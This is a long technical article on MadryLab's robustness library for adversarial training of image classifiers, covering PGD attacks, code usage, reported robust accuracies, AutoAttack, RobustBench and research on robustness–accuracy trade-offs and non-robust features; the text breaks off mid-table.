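# The MadryLab robustness library for adversarial training of vision models

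## How the library trains and attacks image classifiers

The robustness library is an open-source Python package for training, testing and probing image classifiers, especially those meant to keep working when someone tampers with the image. Students in MadryLab, Aleksander Madry's research group at MIT, built it on the deep-learning framework PyTorch and released it in August 2019. Its original authors are Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas, Shibani Santurkar and Dimitris Tsipras; MadryLab later added Hadi Salman to the citation. According to the front page of the documentation, MadryLab's *robustness package*, the developers wanted to make it easy to train, evaluate and explore neural networks in general. They used the package in almost all their projects, including those without adversarial training.

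### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. A classifier that correctly labels a photograph of a cat may label it a truck after each pixel's brightness shifts by one or two levels out of 255, a change that people do not notice. Training a network involves computing how its error responds to each weight. An attacker uses the same calculus to compute how the error responds to each pixel, then changes the pixels in the direction that increases the error.

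Researchers define a "slight" change by setting a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change an attacker may make to an image, and stating the norm that measures it. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change over all pixel values, or the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one value. An L2 limit lets the attacker concentrate the change in a few pixels, whereas an L∞ limit lets the attacker change every pixel, but only by a small amount.

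Most experiments with the library use CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. MadryLab's *Using robustness as a general training library (Part 2)* lists the size of a CIFAR image as 32 × 32 × 3 (3,072 values) and that of a typical ImageNet input as 224 × 224 × 3 (150,528 values). The usual network is ResNet-50, which has 50 layers. Shortcut connections carry the signal past some of the layers so that a network this deep can still learn.

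How much an L2 budget can change each pixel value depends on the size of the image. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR, spread evenly, changes each value by 0.5/√3072, about 0.009, or a little over two brightness levels. An L2 budget of 3.0 on ImageNet is six times as large but, spread evenly, also changes each value by about two levels. An L∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR lets every value change by up to eight levels, and changing them all by that much gives an L2 length of about 1.74.

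### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L small. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which is high when the network gives the true label a low probability. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each image with the highest loss an attacker could cause within the budget:

```
min over θ of  E over (x, y) [ max over δ in Δ of  L(θ; x + δ, y) ]
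```

Here x is an image, y is its true label, E is the average over the data, and Δ is the set of permitted changes, such as every δ whose L2 length is at most ε.

The inner step fixes the weights and searches for the δ that maximizes the loss. No formula gives this δ for a deep network, so the library approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and projects the result back onto the permitted set. The outer step then fixes δ and adjusts the weights, treating x + δ as an ordinary training image with its true label.

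The worst δ depends on the weights, but a result in optimisation called Danskin's theorem gives a reason to freeze δ like this. Where the inner maximum is unique and the loss is smooth, the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of the plain loss at the worst-case image. PGD finds only an approximate maximum and real networks are not smooth everywhere, so the theorem motivates the method but does not guarantee it. The attack has to run again for every batch, because a δ that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones. In *advertorch v0.1*, Ding, Wang and Jin (2019) trace both the PGD attack and this form of training to work by Madry and colleagues in 2017.

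### One PGD update by hand

MadryLab's *Input manipulation with pre-trained models* contains the code for the L2 attack. The code divides the gradient by its length, multiplies it by the step size, adds it to the image, and then projects and clips the result.

Suppose an image has only two pixel values, the perturbation δ starts at (0, 0), and the budget ε and the step size are both 0.5. If the gradient of the loss is (3, 4), its length is 5, so the normalised direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the first step gives δ = (0.3, 0.4). This has length 0.5, the maximum allowed. If the gradient at the new point is also (3, 4), a second step moves δ to (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 and exceeds the budget. Projection replaces it with the nearest permitted point. For an L2 ball, this means shrinking δ to length 0.5, which returns it to (0.3, 0.4).

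If the loss keeps rising in one direction, the furthest permitted point in that direction is the worst one, so the attack should stall there. Real losses curve, though, so the gradient can change direction. If the second gradient had been (4, 3), the step would have led to (0.7, 0.7) and the projection to roughly (0.35, 0.35), moving δ along the boundary of the ball towards a point with higher loss.

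Clipping keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. If both pixels started at 0.9, adding (0.3, 0.4) would give 1.2 and 1.3, and the code would cut both to 1. Clipping cannot make the change exceed the budget, because the original values were already between 0 and 1, so it only moves the new values closer to them.

For an L∞ budget the step uses only the sign of each gradient entry. *Torchattacks* (2020), which documents another PyTorch attack collection, gives the update, due to Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, as

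```
x'(t+1) = clip( x'(t) + α · sign(gradient) )
```

where α is the step size and the clip returns each value to within ε of the original. With gradient (3, 4) and α = 0.01 the step is (0.01, 0.01). The difference between 3 and 4 has no effect at all.

Training against a k-step attack takes roughly k + 1 times as much computation per weight update as standard training. This is because each attack step needs a forward pass through the network to get the loss and a backward pass to get the gradient, and the weight update needs one more pair. The defaults in the library's *robustness.defaults* module are 7 attack steps and, for CIFAR, 150 passes over the data in batches of 128 images. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, that is nearly 59,000 weight updates, which require about 470,000 pairs of forward and backward passes with a 7-step attack and more than 1.2 million with a 20-step attack.

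### A training run through the code

A user can run all of this with one command. MadryLab's *Training and evaluating networks via command line* shows that training a robust model instead of a standard one requires changing one flag and supplying the attack settings. The parts are easier to see in the Python code in MadryLab's *Using robustness as a general training library (Part 1)*.

The script creates a dataset object, `CIFAR`, which holds the number of classes, the mean and standard deviation of the pixel values, and the image transformations for training and testing. Its `make_loaders` method produces the batches. The script then passes the dataset and an architecture name to `make_and_restore_model`, which builds a new network or loads a saved one if given a path.

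The library returns a ResNet-50 inside a wrapper, `AttackerModel`. According to MadryLab's *robustness.attacker module*, calling the wrapper on images alone gives ordinary class scores. Calling it with labels and `make_adv=True` runs the attack first, classifies the altered images, and returns both the scores and those images. The wrapper also normalises the images internally (subtracting the dataset's mean and dividing by its spread), so ε refers to plain pixel values between 0 and 1. Normalising before the attack puts ε in different units, which makes results hard to compare.

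The function `check_and_fill_args` fills in settings the user left out and raises an error if an essential one is missing. For CIFAR, it supplies a learning rate of 0.1 that falls tenfold every 50 epochs, momentum of 0.9 and weight decay of 0.0005. It has no defaults for the norm, ε or the attack's step size. That seems right, because the norm and ε define what the model is supposed to be robust against, and the step size affects how well the attack searches for failures.

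Finally, `train_model` runs the training loop and writes to a store from cox, the lab's small logging library. The store keeps the settings and the accuracy figures for each logged epoch, alongside files holding the latest and best weights. The command-line walkthrough still describes a table of checkpoints that, according to MadryLab's *CHANGELOG*, version 1.2 removed as a duplicate.

The documentation's CIFAR example uses an L2 budget of 0.5, 20 steps and an oddly large step size of 1.5. A step of that length from anywhere inside a ball of radius 0.5 ends at least 1.0 from the centre, so every step must be projected back onto the ball. Before clipping, each new δ then points within about 20 degrees of the newest gradient. Earlier steps therefore have little effect on its direction, and the search can jump from one part of the boundary to another. The `use_best` setting, on by default, reduces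 this problem by keeping the δ with the highest loss instead of the last one.

MadryLab used much smaller steps elsewhere. Its command-line example for Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer and broader classes, uses 7 steps of size 0.5 with ε = 3.0, enough to reach the boundary and move along it a little. To test its released checkpoints, the lab set the step size to 2.5 × ε divided by the number of steps. For ε = 0.5 and 20 steps, that gives 0.0625, which is 1/24 of the step size in the training example. The larger step still produces perturbations within the budget, and it may weaken the attack very little if the loss is nearly linear over so small a ball, but its ratio to ε is a poor one to copy without checking.

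The front page's short attack example has plainer faults. It lacks a comma after the `targeted` setting, so Python rejects it outright. It passes `make_adv` as a variable that nobody has defined, where the wrapper expects `make_adv=True`. It also hands `make_and_restore_model` an argument, `state_dict_path`, that does not exist in the signature in MadryLab's *robustness.model_utils module*. And there is a quieter slip: the example picks a target class by adding a random number from 0 to 8 to the true label, so in one case out of nine the "target" is the correct answer. The same lines appear in MadryLab's *Tools for Robustness*, the package-index page for version 1.0. With images, labels and a model already loaded, a working version of the attack is

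```
shift = torch.randint_like(labels, 1, 10)
scores, attacked = model(images, (labels + shift) % 10,
                         make_adv=True, targeted=True, constraint='inf',
                         eps=0.05, step_size=0.01, iterations=100)
```

### From attack to general image optimiser

The PGD loop takes an image, a loss and a step rule, and the library lets the user replace each of them. The user can therefore run the loop for goals other than producing a wrong label.

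A custom loss is a function of the model, the image and a target that returns one number per image. The `targeted` setting determines whether the loop lowers or raises that number. The lab's main example is representation inversion, a search for an image that produces the same internal activations as another one. It uses an ε of 1,000 and runs for 10,000 steps. No two CIFAR images can be more than √3072 (about 55) apart, so this ε doesn't constrain the search, and the loop simply optimises the image.

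The gradient is replaceable too. An attacker who can query a model but cannot see its weights has no gradient to follow, and the option `est_grad` imitates that position. It estimates the gradient from N queries at a distance R from the image:

```
gradient of f at x  ≈  sum over i of  f(x + R·δᵢ) · δᵢ
```

The δᵢ are random directions, which the code uses in opposite pairs. Each pair contributes the difference between the losses on the two sides of x, multiplied by the direction, so directions in which the loss rises get more weight. The sum omits the constant needed to scale it correctly, but this doesn't affect L2 or L∞ attacks, because their steps discard the gradient's length. The lab's example sets R = 0.5 and N = 100, so each step uses 100 queries.

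With the constraint set to `fourier`, the optimiser adjusts the strengths of the waves that make up an image instead of its individual pixels. The code ignores ε and only keeps the result within the valid range. MadryLab reports that this tends to produce nicer-looking images. The step size needs retuning, and the example uses 5,000. Users who want a different constraint can write their own step class, which must include functions for taking a step, projecting the result and choosing a random start.

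Users can also customise the training loop. According to MadryLab's *robustness.train module*, anyone who supplies a custom training loss must supply a matching loss for the attacker, because otherwise the attack would maximise one quantity while training minimised another. Users can also add a penalty that the attack does not maximise, or call their own function after every iteration. The library supports transfer learning, the reuse of a trained model for a new task, by letting users restrict training to chosen layers.

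### Releases and the papers behind them

The GitHub repository dates from 21 August 2019, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. An archived package-index record for MadryLab's *robustness* package shows that the lab uploaded version 1.0 the same day and a small correction that evening.

The public package came out three months after the lab's May 2019 paper on non-robust features, so it cannot have made that paper possible. The library's authors tie version 1.0 to the code releases for two June 2019 papers, *Learning Perceptually-Aligned Representations via Adversarial Robustness* and *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, and say that the library's image manipulations are exactly those in that code. All four original authors also worked on the May paper and may well have used an unpublished earlier version of the library for it, but they mention none in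 the README or the changelog.

Version 1.1 followed in November 2019 and added support for custom ImageNet subsets and partial training. Version 1.2, the largest update, came in July 2020 with new ImageNet models, two more datasets and mixed-precision training, which saves time by doing part of the arithmetic with fewer digits. Version 1.2.1 added the BREEDS datasets for testing models on unfamiliar subtypes of a class. MadryLab's *Releases* dates that version to 6 August and version 1.2.1.post2 to 1 December. Anaconda's *robustness* gives the year of the December version as 2020 and lists nothing newer.

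### Other toolkits

MadryLab designed its library around training, while most similar toolkits are designed around attacks. CleverHans' *attacks module* defines a common interface for attacks and includes many implementations. Foolbox also has a wide range, including PGD in both norms and more unusual attacks, such as one that only lowers the contrast. Either toolkit is better than MadryLab's package for trying many different attacks on a finished model, because MadryLab's has essentially one attack in several variants.

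AdverTorch, from the company Borealis AI, is the closest in design to MadryLab's library. Ding and colleagues separate the model's output, the loss and the search procedure, so an attack on internal features can use the same inner loop as PGD, much as a custom loss does in MadryLab's code. They also include defences that filter the image before classification, and a way to attack through filters that block gradients. They judged that training algorithms varied too much to package, so they provided example scripts instead, the first for handwritten digits. MadryLab packaged one training algorithm and let users change its settings, which is less general but far quicker for someone who wants a robust ResNet-50.

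The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox has a much wider scope than the MadryLab library. *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* on releasealert.dev describes it as a machine-learning security library that also covers poisoned training data, model theft and leaks of private data. In its documentation, adversarial training is one class within one family of defences.

Alibaba's EasyRobust is closer in purpose to MadryLab's library, since it also supports vision research in PyTorch and supplies trained models, but it covers natural shifts in the data as well as deliberate attacks. SecML-Torch focuses on evaluation. It has its own PGD and minimum-norm attacks (the latter look for the smallest change that fools the model, with no fixed ε), runs others through Foolbox, and can combine several attacks to find the worst result for each image. It also has tools for monitoring an attack as it runs,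 which help when a bug makes the attack fail and the model look robust.

### Upkeep

MadryLab has done little work on the library for years. Ecosyste.ms recorded the last code push on 11 January 2024 and 28 open issues that October. OpenTrain's *adversarial robustness as a prior for learned representations* reported the same last push after a check on 9 May 2026. By mid-2024, Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / MadryLab / robustness issue stats* had counted 71 issues over the project's life, only four of them from the preceding year. Several alternatives have aged too. AdverTorch's developers built it for PyTorch 1.0.0 and 0.4.1, and Ecosyste.ms recorded EasyRobust's last push in June 2024. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, by contrast, has reached 67 releases.

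The repository is also newer than the installable package. Its README cites a paper from October 2021, so the lab edited the repository well after the December 2020 release. A user who installs with `pip` gets the older code.

Current versions of PyTorch are a larger problem. The library's last release fixed an incompatibility with PyTorch 1.7, but the changelog calls this support "preliminary". The lab saved its released checkpoints with PyTorch 1.1.0 and dill 0.2.9, a tool for storing Python objects. From version 2.6, `torch.load` accepts only plain weights and a short list of approved objects by default, as PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki announced in *BC-Breaking Change*, because a checkpoint in the old format can run arbitrary code when it opens. Opening one of the lab's files with a bare `torch.load` is therefore likely to cause an error, though code that names dill explicitly may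 avoid the new default. Setting `weights_only=False` restores the old behaviour and its security risk, so it makes sense only for files from a source the user trusts. For exact reproduction of the lab's results, an isolated environment with a PyTorch version from 2020 is probably easier.

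## What the released models achieve and what robustness costs

MadryLab released trained ResNet-50 classifiers with the library, so users don't have to run adversarial training themselves. Each model's standard accuracy is the share of unmodified test images it labels correctly, and its robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under every permitted perturbation.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

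An image has too many possible perturbations to check them all. Even if an attacker could only raise or lower each of a CIFAR image's 3,072 values by a fixed amount, there would be 2^3072 images to check. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, meaning that no known method stays fast as the problem grows.

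Researchers therefore run an attack such as PGD and count the images the model still classifies correctly. If PGD finds a perturbation that makes the model classify a cat as a truck, the model is not robust on that image. If PGD finds nothing, the model may be robust there, or PGD may have missed a perturbation that works. The measured score is thus an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. For example, an attack that changed nothing would give a "robust accuracy" equal to the standard accuracy.

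Certification methods prove that no permitted perturbation can change the label, which gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues point out that this bound is often far too low, especially for models trained without certification in mind.

### Scores of the released models

MadryLab tested its models with 20-step and 100-step PGD. The table shows the main results, with all accuracies in per cent.

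| Dataset and norm | Training ε | Standard accuracy | Test ε | Robust, 20 steps | Robust, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0 | 95.25 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.25 | 92.77 | 0.5 | 62.30 | 62.13 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.5 | 90.83 | 0.5 | 70.17 | 70.11 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 1.0 | 81.62 | 0.5 | 68.63 | 68.61 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 8/255 | 87.03 | 8/255 | 53.49 | 53.29 |
| ImageNet, L2 | 0 | 76.13 | 3.0 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
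| ImageNet, L2 | 3.0 | 57.90 | 3.0 | 35.16 | 35.09 |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 4/255 | 62.42 | 4/255 | 33.58 | 33.38 |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 8/255 | 47.91 | 4/255 | 33.06 | 33.03 |

On CIFAR-10, training at ε = 0.25 lowers standard accuracy by about 2.5 points and raises robust accuracy at a test ε of 0.5 from almost nothing to 62%. Increasing the training ε from 0.5 to 1.0 lowers standard accuracy by another nine points and slightly reduces robust accuracy at a test ε of 0.5. The larger training ε helps only against stronger attacks. At a test ε of 1.0, it raises robust accuracy from 40.47% to 52.72%.

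The tradeoff between robustness and accuracy is much worse on ImageNet. The L2 model loses 18 points of standard accuracy, and an attacker using the full budget still fools it on nearly two-thirds of the images. Robustness also falls quickly beyond the training budget. The CIFAR-10 L∞ model's accuracy under attack drops from 53.49% to 18.13% when the attacker's budget doubles to 16/255.

MadryLab made the step size proportional to ε and inversely proportional to the number of steps, so the steps always add up to 2.5 times the radius of the permitted ball. Using 100 steps lowered the robust models' scores by at most about half a point, and MadryLab took this as a reason not to try more. The lab also reused its standard models' training hyperparameters without tuning them, and expected tuning to add a few points. The scores are a 2019 baseline for adversarial training and were not meant to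 show the best results it could achieve.

### AutoAttack

Agreement between 20 and 100 steps means this search has levelled off, but a different search might still find more failures. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that PGD's loss usually plateaus after a few iterations, so the number of iterations is a poor guide to an attack's strength. They traced PGD's failures to its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss.

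The trouble with cross-entropy is that its gradient shrinks as the network becomes more certain. Suppose someone multiplies all of a network's class scores by 100. No decision changes, but a lead of 2 over the next class becomes a lead of 200, and the probability of that class falls to about e^−200, which 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero. The gradient is then zero as well and PGD has no direction to follow, so the model looks robust. Croce and Hein replaced cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio, where z denotes the class scores:

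```
DLR = −(z_true − highest other z) / (highest z − third-highest z)
```

With scores of 10, 8 and 4 and the first class correct, the loss is −2/6. Multiplying the scores by 100 leaves it unchanged.

Their test suite, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that survived the previous ones. The first is a version of PGD that starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If too few steps have raised the loss, or the best loss has stalled, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far. The second runs the same search with a targeted form of the new loss, aiming at nine wrong classes one after another. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The last, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients, which helps against models whose gradients are misleading.

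Croce and Hein ran it on 49 models with no random component and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one. For 13 of them the drop exceeded ten points, and one defence went from 31.4% to zero. MadryLab's models held up fairly well:

| Model | 100-step PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2, ε = 0.5 | 70.11 | 69.24 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞, ε = 8/255 | 53.29 | 49.25 |
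| ImageNet, L2, ε = 3.0 | 35.09 | 28.3 |
| ImageNet, L∞, ε = 4/255 | 33.38 | 27.6 |

On the CIFAR-10 L∞ model, the adaptive step size with the old loss lowered the score to 51.72%, while the targeted search with the new loss lowered it to 49.32% by itself. The loss and targeting therefore seem to have mattered more than the step size.

The ImageNet gaps are larger, but they are less precise because Croce and Hein used only 1,000 images, which gives a sampling error of about 1.4 points. Their L2 sample also seems to have been slightly harder than usual, since the model scored 55.3% on it without any attack, compared with MadryLab's 57.90%. Some of the seven-point gap may therefore come from the choice of images.

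### RobustBench

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack as its standard test. Its organisers run the evaluation themselves and fix the perturbation budgets at 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in L∞ for ImageNet. They exclude models with zero gradients, random behaviour or an optimisation loop inside the classifier, because such designs often defeat the standard attacks without making the model much more robust. If another attack reduces a model's accuracy further than AutoAttack does, they report that result too. Croce and colleagues accept that the exclusions may bias the leaderboard, but they prefer a narrower list that people can trust.

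The package page for Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues' *RobustBench* lists MadryLab's CIFAR-10 L∞ model as `Engstrom2019Robustness`, with 87.03% standard and 49.25% robust accuracy. As of May 2026, it ranked 71st of 76, and the last entry was a standard model with 0% robust accuracy. The top entry, from 2024, had 93.68% standard and 73.71% robust accuracy. It was a WideResNet-94-16, a network with 94 layers that are much wider than those of an ordinary ResNet. The table may be out of date, since its newest entries are from 2024 and Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench* recorded no code push in the 11 months before its check.

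### A theorem about the trade-off

All of MadryLab's robust models are less accurate on ordinary images than their standard counterparts. This may not be a flaw in the training method. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a simple classification problem in which no method can produce a robust model without losing accuracy.

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. There are also d weak features, each drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

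Suppose d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. A single weak feature has the right sign about 51% of the time. The average of all the weak features has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right about 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for high standard accuracy should therefore rely on the average. But an L∞ attacker with a budget of 2η = 0.06 can shift every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong label. This moves the mean of the average to −0.03y, so its sign is almost always wrong. The same budget is too small to flip the sign of the strong feature, which would take a change of more than 1.

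The theorem covers every possible classifier. If p is at least 0.5 and below 1, and the attacker has an L∞ budget of at least 2η, then

```
standard accuracy ≥ 1 − δ   implies   robust accuracy ≤ (p / (1 − p)) · δ
```

With p = 0.95 and 99% standard accuracy, δ is 0.01 and the bound is 19 × 0.01, or 19%.

The reason is easiest to see by counting the cases in which the strong feature and the weak features point to different labels. On unmodified data this happens 5% of the time, whenever the strong feature is wrong. A classifier with 1% error can side with the strong feature in at most a fifth of those cases. The attack reverses the weak features, so now the two disagree in the 95% of cases where the strong feature is right. The inputs look exactly like the earlier conflicts, and the classifier must treat them the same way. It therefore follows the strong feature, and gets the label right,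 at most a fifth of the time. A fifth of 95% is 19%. (Spending the permitted errors elsewhere does not help, as the full proof shows.)

The ceiling on robust accuracy rises steeply as standard accuracy falls slightly. It is 76% at 96% standard accuracy and 95% at 95% standard accuracy. A classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches the 95% ceiling. Extra training data cannot remove the conflict between standard and robust accuracy, because the theorem holds even when the distribution is fully known.

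The theorem cannot establish that photographs resemble this distribution, so Tsipras and colleagues relied on experiments. L∞ adversarial training at 8/255 lowered their CIFAR-10 network's standard accuracy from 92.20% to 79.57%. Mixing unmodified images into each batch raised standard accuracy to 84.72% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.93% to 37.56%. However, with very few training examples, adversarial training improved standard accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, apparently because it acted as extra data.

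### Separated classes, more data and larger networks

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real image classes do not overlap in the way the theorem requires. They measured the L∞ distance from each image to the nearest image with a different label. In CIFAR-10, the smallest such distance was 0.212 between training images and 0.220 between test and training images. The usual attack budget is 0.031, so two images with different labels would stay far apart even if an attacker moved each towards the other. They found the same for MNIST, Restricted ImageNet and SVHN, a set of house-number images, after removing a few duplicates and very noisy images.

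They then proved that such separation is enough for a classifier to have both perfect accuracy and robustness. If any two classes are at least 2r apart, the classifier can choose the class with the member nearest to the input. A perturbation of size r leaves the input within r of its own class and at least r from every other. In the CIFAR-10 training set, an image perturbed by 0.031 is still at least 0.181 from any image of another class. The distribution in Tsipras and colleagues' theorem does not meet this condition, because its Gaussians overlap and its strong feature is sometimes wrong.

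This is a good answer to the claim that the trade-off is inevitable on these datasets, but it is little help in training a network. The classifier in the proof has access to every possible image in each class, while a real one learns from 50,000 examples and has to generalize to the rest. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that distances in a finite dataset cannot prove that the underlying classes never come close, though they expect close pairs to be too rare to matter on the test sets.

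In their own experiments, the weak spot appeared to be generalisation from training images to new ones. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network reached 99.84% standard accuracy on its training images but 83.51% on test images. Its robust accuracy was 43.51% on test images, about 50 points lower than on training images. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, narrowed these gaps. With TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises changes in the network's output, dropout raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.58% to 52.32% and left standard accuracy about the same. With plain adversarial training, dropout improved only standard accuracy.

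If generalisation is the problem, more data should improve both standard and robust accuracy, and the RobustBench entries suggest that it does. Croce and colleagues list two versions of the same WideResNet-70-16 from a 2020 paper. Extra training data raised its standard accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10% and its robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87%. Size helps too, though less in this comparison. In a 2023 paper on training with generated images, moving from a WideResNet-28-10 to a 70-16 raised standard accuracy from 92.44% to 93.25% and robust accuracy from 67.31% to 70.69%. An 18-layer network trained on generated images in 2021 matched the standard accuracy of MadryLab's ResNet-50 and beat its robust accuracy by nine percentage points.

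In L2, the leading CIFAR-10 entry has 95.54% standard accuracy, slightly above MadryLab's standard ResNet-50, and 84.97% robust accuracy at ε = 0.5. But its network is far larger and was trained on much more data, so this comparison doesn't show that robustness no longer lowers standard accuracy. A fair test would use a standard model of the same size trained on the same data. In L∞, the top entry's accuracy still falls 20 points under attack. The trade-off between robustness and standard accuracy looks real for a given network and dataset, but its size depends heavily on both.

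Tsipras and colleagues had allowed for this outcome. They argued that even where a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, current networks may get part of their accuracy from fragile patterns, and would lose that part when robust training stops them from using those patterns.

### Robustness to unfamiliar subclasses

Robust accuracy measures how well a model withstands an attacker who can make only small changes to an image, and it is a poor guide to how the model handles other changes. Croce and colleagues report that, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, a standard model classified 74.4% correctly and MadryLab's L∞ model only 38.8%. Adversarial training does help on average across many types of corruption.

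In subpopulation shift, the classes stay the same, but the test images, which are unaltered, show kinds of object that were missing from the training set. In *BREEDS*, Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) built benchmarks for this shift from ImageNet, whose classes belong to a hierarchy of word meanings called WordNet. They first edited the hierarchy to group things by appearance, because WordNet puts umbrellas and roofs together as "coverings". They then treated the groups at one level of the hierarchy as superclasses and randomly split the ImageNet classes within each one between training and testing.

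In the LIVING-17 task, for instance, one of the 17 superclasses is "ape". The network trains on gibbons and orangutans, all labelled "ape", and must then recognise gorillas and chimpanzees as apes.

The table gives ResNet-50 accuracies in per cent. The last two columns show networks that Santurkar and colleagues trained adversarially in L2 with MadryLab's library.

| Task | Familiar subclasses, standard model | Unfamiliar, standard model | Unfamiliar, ε = 0.5 | Unfamiliar, ε = 1 |
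|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENTITY-13 | 91.54 | 62.48 | 63.01 | 61.21 |
| ENTITY-30 | 89.26 | 51.18 | 50.72 | 50.99 |
| LIVING-17 | 92.40 | 58.22 | 55.97 | 54.64 |
| NON-LIVING-26 | 88.13 | 41.82 | 42.57 | 41.69 |

The standard model loses between 29 and 46 points. To check that the tasks were fair, Santurkar and colleagues showed online workers example images from two unnamed superclasses and asked them to sort new images between the two. The workers' accuracy fell only slightly when the new images came from unfamiliar subclasses, and on ENTITY-30 and LIVING-17 the drop was within the margin of error. Choosing between two groups is much easier than choosing among 17, so the workers' results can't be compared directly with the table. On the same two-way task, the best network did better than the workers on familiar subclasses but worse on unfamiliar ones.

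Adversarial training made almost no difference to accuracy on unfamiliar subclasses. The changes ranged from a gain of 0.75 points to a loss of 3.6, with 95% confidence intervals of ±1.2 to ±2.5 points on each figure. Because robust models start with lower accuracy, Santurkar and colleagues preferred to measure the share of its original accuracy that a model keeps. Adversarial training at ε = 0.5 raised that share from 68% to 70% on ENTITY-13 but lowered it from 63% to 62% on LIVING-17. The small effect is not very surprising, because an L2 budget of 0.5 spread over a full-size ImageNet image changes each value by about a third of a brightness level, which is much less than the difference between a gorilla and a gibbon.

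The results were a little better when Santurkar and colleagues retrained only the final layer on images of the unfamiliar subclasses. The ResNet-50 trained at ε = 0.5 then beat the standard one on all four tasks, by 0.8 to 2.3 points. With the smaller ResNet-18, the robust model was 0.4 to 1.8 points behind the standard one.

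## Non-robust features as an explanation of adversarial examples

Earlier work had mostly treated adversarial examples as faults in the network, caused by overfitting or by the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. In the lab's May 2019 paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues developed the suspicion that networks get part of their accuracy from fragile patterns into a general explanation of adversarial examples. They argued that networks are vulnerable because they have learned these patterns, which really do predict the label.

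### Useful, robust and non-robust features

A feature, in their framework, is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. It could measure how furry an image looks, or something no person would notice. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful if it correlates with the label:

```
E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ,   with ρ > 0
```

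It is γ-robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after an attacker has chosen the worst change δ from the permitted set Δ:

```
E[ inf over δ in Δ of  y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ
```

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0, so under attack it points to the wrong class on average.

The artificial distribution in Tsipras and colleagues' theorem contains both robust and non-robust features. The average of its 10,000 weak features, rescaled to variance 1, is non-robust. Its usefulness is about 0.95, but an L∞ attack of 0.06 lowers this to about −0.95. The strong feature, which is right 95% of the time, is slightly less useful without an attack, at 0.90, but the same attack lowers its usefulness only to 0.84.

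A classifier in this framework adds up weighted features and predicts the sign of the total. The simplest training loss is minus the average of the label y times that total, so it depends on how useful each feature is for predicting the label but not on how robust the feature is. If image data contain brittle patterns that predict the label, standard training will use them, and an attacker can then reverse them. Adversarial training discourages the use of such patterns because it computes the loss after the attacker has reversed them. On this account, the vulnerability comes partly from the data, and repairing flaws in the network would not remove it.

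The argument also explains attack transfer, where an adversarial example made for one model can fool another. Two networks trained on similar photographs are likely to learn the same non-robust features.

Most of this explanation follows easily if image data contain patterns that are predictive but brittle. Nobody can list the features of a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues tested that premise by building new training sets.

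### A training set built from a robust model

Ilyas et al. started with a ResNet-50 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5. For each training image x, they picked another training image at random and altered it over 1,000 gradient steps until its representation (the activations of the robust model's penultimate layer) was close to that of x. They gave the altered image x's label. The altered image shares with x the features the robust model responds to. Anything left over from the starting image has no systematic link to the label, because they chose that image without regard to x's class. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard model's representations.

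They then trained new networks on these images with standard training and tested them on the original CIFAR-10 test set. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Training method and images | Standard accuracy | Robust, L2 ε = 0.25 | Robust, L2 ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Standard, images from the standard model | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |
| Standard, images from the robust model | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
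| Adversarial, original images | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |

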